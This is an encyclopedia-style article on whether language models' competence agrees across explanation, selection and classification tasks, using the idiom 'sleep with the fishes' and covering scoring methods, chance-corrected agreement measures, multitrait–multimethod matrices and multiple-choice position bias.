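# Consistency of language model competence across explanation, selection and classification tasks

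## Testing the same knowledge with different tasks

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and people find out what it knows by giving it tasks. Many tasks can draw on the same knowledge. A model that has learned what a word means might define it, pick a synonym from a list or decide whether somebody used it as an insult. Consistency of competence is the extent to which success on one such task goes together with success on the others. The subject draws on linguistics and psychology, where the same puzzle arose much earlier about children and animals, and on the design of benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 to early 2026, so the scores come from systems older than the strongest ones at the end of 2026.

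### One phrase and four requests

"Sleep with the fishes" is an English idiom, a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. Wiktionary's *sleep with the fishes* defines it as being dead, "with one's corpse disposed of in a body of water", dates its earliest known use to 1833, and credits the film *The Godfather* (1972) with popularizing it. People used it in vows to kill long before the film. Grammarphobia's *sleeping with the fishes* (2011), a language blog post, quotes a July 1905 magazine story about a Russian torpedo boat whose crew had pledged to send some rebels to sleep with the fishes.

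A tester could put the phrase to a model in four ways:

- Explain what "sleep with the fishes" means.
- Choose its equivalent: (a) to be dead, with the body in the water; (b) to nap near fish; (c) to keep calm in a crisis; (d) to go out on a boat before dawn.
- Say whether "keep talking and you'll sleep with the fishes" is a threat, yes or no.
- Use the phrase in a sentence.

The example is an illustration with imagined answers, and no experiment lies behind it.

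A model could easily explain the idiom "sleep with the fishes" and still misjudge whether a sentence containing it is a threat. The web has many dictionary entries for the idiom, and a model can explain it well by reproducing one. But a dictionary entry covers only the phrase, without a speaker or listener. "Keep talking and you'll sleep with the fishes" is, on its surface, an instruction followed by a prediction. To recognize the threat, a reader has to infer that the speaker wants the talking to stop and is hinting that they will cause the listener's death. A ship's officer who tells a careless sailor "keep skipping the safety drill and you'll sleep with the fishes" uses the same idiom and grammar to give a warning. A model that took the first sentence for a warning too would answer that it isn't a threat, even if it can explain the idiom correctly.

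The opposite can also happen. A model might have learned only that the phrase is associated with gangsters, and answer "yes" to every sentence that contains it. It would get the threat question right, but it would also call "the old pirate sleeps with the fishes now" a threat.

What counts as a threat depends on who is judging it. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), according to the U.S. Courts summary, a true threat is a serious expression that the speaker means to commit an act of unlawful violence, and prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless about how threatening the words were. Under *Violence and incitement*, Meta's rule for posts on its platforms, the company needs additional information or context before it acts on coded statements that do not spell out the method of violence. In *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, Meta adds that it looks for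 a number of signals that a threat is veiled or implicit. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked the company to ensure that the rule permits an "advisory warning", according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024). If a model answered a yes-or-no question about a threat with "I would need to know who sent this to whom", it would fail the question, even though it would be doing roughly what Meta's rule requires.

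### Reading an answer from a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A short paragraph about the idiom might take a hundred rounds.

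Testers get answers out of this process in two ways. The first is to let the model write a text answer and then mark it. Marking is difficult because no simple comparison with a stored answer will accept both "dead in the river" and "murdered, with the body dumped at sea", though both are decent explanations. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the key problem of evaluation, because the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models themselves. So testers pay people to mark the answers, use a model judge (a language model that grades another model's free text), or restrict the answer to something a simple program can match, such as a letter.

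The alternative skips the writing. The tester supplies the candidate answers and computes the probability that the model gives to each, which yields a probability answer. For a prompt x and a candidate y made of m tokens, the score is a sum over the tokens:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so nearly every extra token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. In an invented example, "to nap near fish" has four tokens and a total of −6, while "to be dead, with the body in the water" has ten tokens and a total of −9. The raw totals select the first answer, which is wrong. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −1.5 and −0.9, which selects the correct answer even though the model is the same. Biderman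 and colleagues describe this correction and others, including dividing by length in bytes and subtracting the score the answer would get without the question.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that a tester may score an answer by the probability of the option's letter or of the answer's full wording. Some tests called multiple choice print all the options in the prompt, while others show the model only the question and score each option separately as a continuation. In the second kind, the model never sees the options side by side, so it cannot reach an answer by elimination.

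Access and computation often determine whether researchers use probability answers or text answers. Many companies' interfaces do not reveal probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, uses probability answers for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and text answers for closed ones. Probability answers also take little computation, because scoring a handful of options takes one run of the model per option, whereas a written answer takes one run per token (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025). Text answers, though, are closer to how people use chatbots. The two methods can disagree about the same model and the same question, as *My Answer is C* (2024) found when it compared first-token probabilities with the text the models went on to write. Comparing a selection score from probabilities with an explanation score from written text therefore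 changes both the task and the method of reading the model's answer.

### What each task demands besides the phrase

A task format is what a tester asks a model to do with an item and the form the answer must take. Five formats matter most here.

| Task format | Request for this phrase | Form of the answer | Success by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation task | State what the phrase means | Free text | Almost never |
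| Selection task | Pick the equivalent from four options | One option | One time in four |
| Classification task | Label a sentence as a threat or not | One label | One time in two |
| Production task | Write a sentence that uses the phrase | Free text | Almost never |
| Judging task | Rate somebody's sentence from 1 to 3 | A number | One time in three |

An explanation task is one kind of open-ended question, which the model answers in its own words instead of choosing from options. The model has to put the meaning into words and stop at a sensible level of detail. The prompt can also contain hints. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), a study of idioms, asks the model to write out an idiom's meaning and tells it that idioms always differ in meaning from their literal words, so the model doesn't have to notice this itself.

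In *Involvement of Executive Functions in Idiom Comprehension*, Lacroix, Troles and colleagues (2024) tested children and adults with a multiple-choice task, which they point out demands less language production than explaining an idiom. They also cite earlier work in which children start to understand idioms at about five but learn to explain them mainly between six and eleven, and keep improving through adolescence, so a six-year-old may well understand an idiom without being able to explain it.

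Selection tasks do not require composing an answer, but the options introduce other demands and shortcuts. *How Does Understanding of Social Situations and Other’s Intention Contribute to Idiom* uses an idiom questionnaire for people that offers the correct meaning, two literal readings and an unrelated answer. Someone who does not know the idiom, but knows that idioms are not literal, can rule out two options and guess between the others. This shortcut is less effective in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a test for language models. Its four options are the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a distractor of each kind, and the literal meaning is correct whenever the accompanying sentence or dialogue uses the phrase literally. A right answer is more informative because the model has to read the context as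 well as know the idiom, but a wrong answer is harder to diagnose because either step could have failed.

Classification also requires the model to know where a category's boundary lies, as the threat question showed. The label is short and easy to mark, but it doesn't show why the model chose it.

A model can pass a production task, such as using an idiom in a sentence, without knowing what the idiom means. "My uncle often says 'sleep with the fishes'" uses the phrase but doesn't show that its writer understands it. A tester can ask for a sentence that makes the meaning clear, but somebody then has to judge whether it does. A model may also refuse to write anything that sounds like a death threat, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knows the idiom. Judging tasks test different things depending on what the judge receives. The rating prompt in *Memorization or Reasoning?* supplies the idiom's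 figurative meaning along with the sentence, so it tests whether a model can compare a sentence with a given meaning. A model could do that for an idiom it had never seen.

To compare formats, researchers use matched items, which test the same model on the same facts, phrases or concepts in two or more formats. Comparing raw scores on these items is not enough to measure agreement, partly because the chance of guessing correctly varies by format. A score of 60 per cent is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, but only slightly above the 50 per cent expected with two labels.

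### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on one occasion. Noam Chomsky brought the distinction into linguistics in the 1960s, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* for applying it to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". People who know the grammar well can also fail to understand long sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, because they run out of working memory.

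Firestone gives two examples in which changing the task helped show whether an ability was hidden or missing. Babies drop their toys as though they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists used a task that required no control over the hands, watching a puppet show in which some objects floated without support, the babies stared longer at the floating objects. They knew that things fall, but their everyday behaviour had hidden it. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, which might have been because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. This is better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

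Some people are uneasy about saying that a model "knows" something, since this may assume a human sort of mind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without that assumption. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are quick to suspect that models perform well without competence, but slow to consider that a model may be competent when it performs badly.

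They call one source of the second kind of error auxiliary task demands, meaning whatever a test requires besides the ability it targets. Such a demand must be independent of that ability and must make performance worse. Replying with a bare letter is plainly auxiliary to knowing an idiom. Recognising a threat is a harder case, because it involves reasoning about speakers and their intentions. That reasoning is auxiliary if the tester wants to know whether the model has the dictionary meaning, but it is most of what the test is meant to measure if the tester wants to know whether the model understands the idiom in use. Much of the dispute over what a gap between tasks proves is about which ability the test should target.

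*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a different way to separate competence from performance in language models. It treats the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text as competence, and the model's responses to prompts as performance. This is straightforward to apply to grammar, because a tester can compare the probabilities of a correct sentence and an incorrect one without asking the model to judge them. It is much less obvious which two strings to compare to find out whether a model recognises a threat.

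### One format in the test, another in use

An ability such as understanding idioms is a construct, meaning that it cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a long-standing requirement from psychology to models, namely that several measurements of the same construct should share some signal, apart from the errors specific to each. If explaining, choosing and classifying all measure understanding, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which researchers can check only by testing more than one format.

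Many benchmarks still use a single response format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Multiple choice was the only response format in 18.5% of them, free response in 17.8%, short free response of a few words in 13.2%, and other structured formats in 8.6%, for a total of 58%. Response format is a coarser category than task format, since a free-text benchmark may include both explaining and producing. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

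Consistent scores cannot replace such evidence, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of its target, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out. Whether a score supports claims about behaviour after release is a separate question. The issue also persists in newer models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, still treats the failure to apply a concept after defining it correctly as a gap between knowing and doing within language.

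A woman who receives the message "sleep with the fishes" from a former partner may ask a chatbot what it means and whether to worry. A platform's moderation system has to label the same message, usually without giving an explanation. A novelist may want a chatbot to write the phrase as dialogue for a gangster, and the company that runs the chatbot has to decide whether to allow that. A platform that chose its moderation model for a high multiple-choice score on idioms would be assuming, without having measured it, that the score correlates with moderation performance.

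## Measuring agreement between tasks

### Why two accuracy scores are not enough

Suppose a model correctly explains 180 of 200 phrases. In a separate task, it reads one sentence containing each phrase, labels the sentence harmful or harmless, and gets 160 right. Its scores of 90% and 80% don't show whether the 20 phrases it explained incorrectly appear in the 40 sentences it mislabeled. A tester would have to know that before claiming that the two abilities are related.

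The totals limit how many phrases the model can have got right in both tasks. The maximum is 160, because it classified only 160 correctly. The minimum is 140, because it made 20 errors in explanation and 40 in classification, so at most 60 of the 200 phrases have an error. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of how compressing a model changes its answers, proves the general rule that, for accuracies a and b, the share of items right both times lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. If success in explaining a phrase had no bearing on success in classifying it, the expected overlap would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 200 = 144 phrases.

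Every row of this table has the same two accuracies, 90% and 80%:

| Overlap | Both right | Only explained | Only classified | Both wrong | Raw agreement | Conditional failure rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 140 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 70% | 22% | −0.15 |
| Independent tasks | 144 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 74% | 20% | 0 |
| Worked example | 150 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 17% | 0.23 |
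| Largest possible | 160 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 90% | 11% | 0.62 |

In the worked example, the model was right on both tasks for 150 of the 200 phrases and wrong on both for 10. Raw agreement is the share of phrases in these two groups, (150 + 10)/200, or 80%. Agreement would have been 74% even if the tasks were unrelated, because a model that is usually right on each task is usually right on both.

The conditional failure rate is the share of correctly explained phrases that the model then misclassified, which is 30/180, or 17%. It is probably the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust a label after reading a good explanation. It means little without the overall classification error rate, which is 20%. A correct explanation therefore lowers the risk of a wrong label by about three percentage points. The model misclassified 10 of the 20 phrases it could not explain, so a failed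 explanation raises the risk much more than a correct one lowers it. The rate also changes if the two tasks are swapped, since the model failed to explain 10 of the 160 phrases it classified correctly, or 6%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected from unrelated tasks:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement here is 0.9 × 0.8 for two successes plus 0.1 × 0.2 for two failures, or 0.74, so κ = (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

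Psychologists and doctors have long used kappa to compare two people's judgements. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used it to compare which images people and image-recognition networks classified correctly. The networks shared errors with one another more consistently than people did, but agreement between networks and people was close to chance in two of the three main experiments. Geirhos and colleagues warn that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient to show that two systems use the same strategy, since two sorting programs can return identical lists by different steps. Similarly, a positive kappa between two tasks done by one model could come from two separately learned skills, because common phrases are likely to be easier than rare ones in every format.

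Kappa can be misleading when a model is very accurate. If the model explained all 200 phrases correctly but classified only 160 correctly, kappa would be exactly 0, and the same is true for any other classification score below 200. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They also show that a difference between the two accuracies limits how high kappa can go, which is why it can't exceed 0.62 in the table. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In their simulations, a 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and for the worked example a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.39. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping the interval, which means drawing 200 phrases at random from the original 200 with repeats allowed, recomputing kappa, doing this many times and reporting the middle 95% of the results.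 Reporting the four counts as well lets readers compute whichever measure they prefer.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Kappa allows for coincidences between two tasks. It does nothing about lucky guesses within one of them, which need their own correction:

chance-corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that the model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, succeeding with probability c. Its score is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula. A score of 80% on a yes-or-no task becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. The same score on four-option questions becomes (0.8 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.73. The 90% score for explaining idioms hardly changes, because a guess is very unlikely to produce a correct explanation.

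On a yes-or-no task, a shortcut is to double the error rate. The model made 40 errors in 200. If every error was a guess and half of its guesses were correct, it guessed on about 80 phrases and knew the other 120, which again gives 60%. In symbols, (s − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 − 2(1 − s). The potemkin rate, a measure of how often models misuse concepts they can define, applies this doubling to a conditional failure rate. In the worked example, that would turn 17% into 33%.

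The correction for guessing is crude because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly between the labels. A model that habitually answers "harmful" does neither. If 80% of the test sentences are harmful, a model that always gives that label scores 80%, and its corrected score is 0.6 even though it has shown no knowledge. Testers can prevent this by using equal numbers of each label. A misconception can also push a score below chance, which makes the corrected score negative.

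Lucky guesses also distort agreement. Suppose a model knows the same 180 of 200 phrases in both formats and doesn't know the other 20. It explains none of those 20 correctly but guesses 10 of their labels. The conditional failure rate is 0, as it should be, but kappa is about 0.64 even though the model's knowledge is identical in the two tasks. A kappa well below 1 is therefore weak evidence of a gap when one of the tasks is easy to guess.

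### Four things called consistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, with some authors giving none. At least four different properties go by the name:

- **Repeated runs:** the model gives the same answer when somebody puts the same question again, word for word.
- **Paraphrase:** it gives the same answer to "Is this a threat?" and "Is the speaker threatening somebody?"
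- **Task format:** it explains the idiom correctly and also picks the right equivalent, or labels a sentence containing it correctly.
- **Logical links:** having stated that a man who sleeps with the fishes is dead, it does not go on to answer that he might come to dinner.

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that one published "consistency rate" can describe agreement across ten prompts or across five random seeds. A model can easily be consistent in one of these ways and not the other. If the software always picks the most likely token, repeated runs should give the same answer, but the answer may still change when the prompt is reworded.

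In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in that setting, using factual and mathematical questions with carefully checked paraphrases. Average accuracy mostly changed by less than five percentage points. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, did not change when Faghih and colleagues used its majority result across wordings. But for 23% of the questions, that result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the grade for the original wording. Gains on some questions had cancelled out losses on others, much as the two accuracies in the 200-phrase example don't show which phrases the model failed. Larger models were steadier. For GPT-4.1, the grade changed on 9% of the same questions and 3% of school mathematics questions.

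*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, for about 70–85% of multiple-choice questions, an average model gave the same answer to every paraphrase. So when a tester compares one explanation prompt with one classification prompt, some of the gap may come from the particular wording of each prompt.

### Looking at many answers to one question

A single answer doesn't show whether the model was sure of it. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead collects 100 answers to each question, spread over 20 paraphrases, and sorts the question into one of five "knowledge statuses". The examples below illustrate the statuses for a question with three options, using invented percentages and listing the correct option first.

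| Status | What the model favours | Example split |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | The correct answer alone | 80 / 10 / 10 |
| Conflicting correct | The correct answer and a wrong one about equally | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Absent | Nothing in particular | 33 / 33 / 34 |
| Conflicting wrong | Two wrong answers about equally | 10 / 45 / 45 |
| Consistent wrong | One wrong answer | 10 / 80 / 10 |

A series of statistical tests assigns the status. The status is "absent" if significantly more than half the responses are invalid, such as refusals or answers outside the options, or if the valid answers are consistent with random guessing. Later tests drop the options that the model clearly disfavours and check whether one of the remaining two is significantly ahead. With 100 answers, a true preference of 55 to 45 will usually fail that last check and count as conflicting, so the status depends partly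 on how many answers the tester collects.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and found that consistent knowledge, right or wrong, was more common than conflicting knowledge. Every question had three options, including those from two originally open-ended datasets, so the experiment did not compare formats. It would be worth extending it to do so. A phrase that changes from consistent correct when the model explains it to consistent wrong when the model classifies it is a far more serious problem than one that changes from consistent correct to conflicting correct, but in a table of single answers each could appear as one conditional failure.

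Another approach is to ask about related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they added misleading context to the prompts, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Perfect agreement across repeated runs had not made the answers robust. Their alternative, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines a target question with about eight neighbouring ones on average, covering prerequisites, implications and associated facts:

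score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same frequencies for its m neighbours. If a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the product of those four is 0.36 and its fourth root is about 0.77. One neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score to zero, which seems harsh, since a person can know what an idiom means without knowing which film made it famous.

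Still, the neighbour score predicted how well models resisted misleading context. Xu and colleagues took facts that Qwen3 had answered with perfect consistency and compared those in the top and bottom 35% by neighbour score. When simulated peers steered the model towards a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 82.4% in the top group and 70.8% in the bottom group. The bottom group also did worse in the other three models they tested. The experiment did not test whether a high neighbour score also predicts success in another task format.

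An earlier experiment came closer to comparing forms of one task. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) had GPT-3.5 translate a question and then answer both versions, reasoning that a model that understands the content should give the same answer in either language. One task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model agreed with its own English answers on 84% of items after translating them into German and 76% after translating them into Chinese, compared with 99% when it repeated the test in English. Across both tasks and all translation directions, agreement ranged from 63% to 86%. Poor translation did not seem to cause the disagreement, because the model was barely more consistent on better-translated items.

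Those figures are raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. On a yes-or-no task, two answers match only when both are right or both are wrong, so kappa can be worked out from the published accuracies. It is about 0.56 for German, 0.42 for Chinese and 0.97 for the repeated English test. The gap looks wider after the correction. The model they tested, GPT-3.5, is obsolete, but their observation about shared mistakes still holds. Two correct answers may come from separate learning in each language, whereas the same mistake in both is less likely to be a coincidence. GPT-3.5 kept 89% of its correct English answers after translation into German and only 67% of its wrong ones. Similarly, a model that explained the idiom "sleep with the fishes" as going scuba diving and then labelled the threat harmless would give better evidence of a link between explaining and classifying than a model that got both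 right.

### Designing a fair comparison

Geirhos and colleagues require both decision-makers to see exactly the same items, which is only partly possible when the task formats differ. A tester can hold the phrase constant, but a classification task needs a sentence around it, which adds its own difficulties. One sentence per phrase, as in the 200-phrase example, is a weak test. With two harmful and two harmless sentences for each phrase, and credit only for getting all four right, the chance of success by random guessing falls from one in two to one in sixteen. Each request also needs a fresh conversation, so that the model cannot read its own explanation before it chooses a label.

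The wrong answers should be comparably tempting in each format. If the correct meaning of a phrase is "to be dead" and the alternatives are "to own an aquarium" and "to win a race", a model can choose correctly with only a vague sense that the phrase is sinister. If the alternatives are "to go into hiding" and "to be in serious debt", the score may well drop even though the model has not changed. Classification scores similarly depend on whether the sentences are obviously harmless or borderline. No common scale measures the difficulty of a set of options against that of a sentence, so the best approach may be to give both tasks to people who know the phrases and keep the items they find about equally easy.

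Scoring should not mix written answers with probability answers, and even among written answers, exact matching can distort the results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked their results against an older comparison of the same models. The rankings matched well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation was 0.25 on four that required open-ended answers in an exact form. They attributed the low correlation to formatting, because the older study had shown the models worked examples and theirs had not, and they dropped the four benchmarks.

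For the idiom test, a tester could have the model write every answer in words, including its choice from a list, and give all the answers to one marker. The marker will still make mistakes, but they will be of the same kind across tasks. These mistakes matter most for explanations. When a lenient marker accepts a vague explanation, the phrase counts as understood, and if the model then mislabels the sentence, the conditional failure rate rises.

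Finally, the tester has to know how often the model's results change when the same task is repeated. Suppose the model classifies the same 200 sentences a second time and the result changes on 24 of them. Then the 40 phrases on which explaining and classifying disagree are weaker evidence of a difference between the tasks, because 24 disagreements arose with no change of format. Ohmer and colleagues' 99% was this sort of baseline, and their 84% is informative because it can be compared with it. Novikova and colleagues caution that sampling with a lot of randomness can exaggerate inconsistency by making models use words they would normally avoid, so the baseline should use the same settings as the main test. If the tester has the resources, running each phrase ten times in each format and comparing the success rates is better than comparing single answers.

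### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

So far the question has been whether one model succeeds on the same phrases in two tasks. Testers can also ask whether the models that do well in one format do well in another. Psychologists faced the same problem when testing people. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit" because a score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the procedure for measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

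Here are invented scores for four models on two subjects, each tested in two formats:

| Model | Choosing, idioms | Choosing, medical terms | Explaining, idioms | Explaining, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 72 | 66 |
| B | 76 | 82 | 50 | 56 |
| C | 68 | 74 | 74 | 80 |
| D | 66 | 60 | 64 | 58 |

And these are the correlations between the columns:

| | Choosing, idioms | Choosing, medical terms | Explaining, idioms |
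|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, medical terms | 0.80 | | |
| Explaining, idioms | 0.10 | −0.10 | |
| Explaining, medical terms | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

A model's score for choosing the meanings of idioms strongly predicts its score for choosing the meanings of medical terms (0.80) but barely predicts its score for explaining idioms (0.10). Model B, for example, is second best at choosing the meanings of idioms and worst at explaining them. These scores depend much more on the task format than on the knowledge being tested. A benchmark with only the two choosing tasks would hide this, because its results would look consistent.

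Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate substantially, which they call convergent validity. The example's correlation of 0.10 is too low. Second, this correlation should be higher than the correlation between tests that share neither trait nor method, and 0.10 is only slightly higher than −0.10. Third, it should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, and the example falls far short. Fourth, the pattern of correlations between traits should be the same for every method, which takes at least three traits to check.

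Agreement can be just as poor in real data. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy measured by word association. Children who thought well of a classmate probably thought well of them in every respect.

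The matrix also gives the four kinds of consistency an order. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, to validity, which is agreement between very different ways. Repeated runs belong at the reliability end, paraphrases are a little closer to validity, and a change from explaining to classifying is closer still. What counts as method, like what counts as an auxiliary task demand, depends on the tester's aim.

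*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes such a matrix for language models and gives the example of a model that handles a Bengali idiom well when asked in English but badly when asked in Bengali. The paper calls this a lack of discriminant validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms it is a failure of convergent validity, because two methods disagree about one trait.

Desai and colleagues applied the idea to actual scores from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks labelled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal, they examined which pairs ranked the models similarly. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The benchmarks contained different questions, and a label as broad as "reasoning" may cover several abilities, so some of the weak agreement within subjects could reflect real differences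 between the abilities tested. The researchers also did not separate out general ability, which may raise a model's scores on every benchmark.

Desai and colleagues counted the way answers were marked as part of a benchmark's "format". Free-text answers marked by a model judge formed a distinct group, while multiple-choice questions and free-text questions marked by exact match did not separate cleanly. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether a model judge was used, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared subject vanished. Some of the apparent difference between choosing an answer and writing one may therefore come from how the answers were marked.

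## Choosing an answer and producing one

Experiments with matched items have found that models choose correctly when they cannot produce the answer, and that they sometimes choose wrongly after working the answer out. Choosing an answer is therefore not just an easier version of producing one, and a selection score cannot be treated as a production score plus some luck.

### Passing without the knowledge

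If a model knows 40 of 100 idioms and guesses blindly on the other 60 in a test with four options per question, it gets about 15 of those 60 right and scores 55%. The correction for guessing recovers the true figure of 40%. If two of the options are always literal readings and the model uses the shortcut of ruling them out, it guesses between the remaining two, gets about 30 of the 60 right and scores 70%. The correction still assumes blind guessing among four options, so it gives 60%. The extra 20 points come from general knowledge about idioms.

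The wording of the options can also help. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a test-taker who hasn't read the question might do well to pick Paris, because people write about it most. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested this strategy on exam questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and school science. For each question, they retrieved the Wikipedia passages closest to the whole set of options, then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. Always picking the option with the most passages scored up to 9.0% above random guessing.

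A model may also favour a particular letter or position. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models after moving every correct answer to the same position. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, llama-30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Its ordinary score of 53.1% was close to the average over the four positions and does not reveal the bias, because gains on A and losses on D cancel out when the answers are evenly spread. This is a serious problem for matched items, since a model may seem to know a phrase or not depending on the position of the correct answer.

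To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had the models answer with the content of an option. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of its success rates across the four positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0, so it had mostly been favouring certain letters. Some other models, including llama-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions. The direction of the preference also varies, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoid D.

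Newer models are steadier, though not everywhere. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. This table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, in Chinese |
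|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

In English, a simple request to think step by step narrowed the gap for six of the eight models tested, and no model's gap was then much above five points. The same request had done little for GPT-3.5 in 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less affected by position in its thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering, than in its ordinary mode. Li and colleagues call models that reason this way nearly immune. GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is a reason to check each language separately. Worked examples can make the problem worse, possibly because their correct answers are not spread evenly over the answer letters.

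### Answering without the question

Language models can score above chance on multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) hid the questions from four open-weight models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 percentage points. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark for which people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were right.

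To test whether memorization explained the results, they then showed the question but filled all four options with the correct answer, or left the options blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores stayed around the baseline. In another test, a model guessed the missing question and then answered the question it had guessed. Among 43 cases in which Llama-2's guessed question was answerable and its answer was correct, 42% of the guessed questions meant the same as the original.

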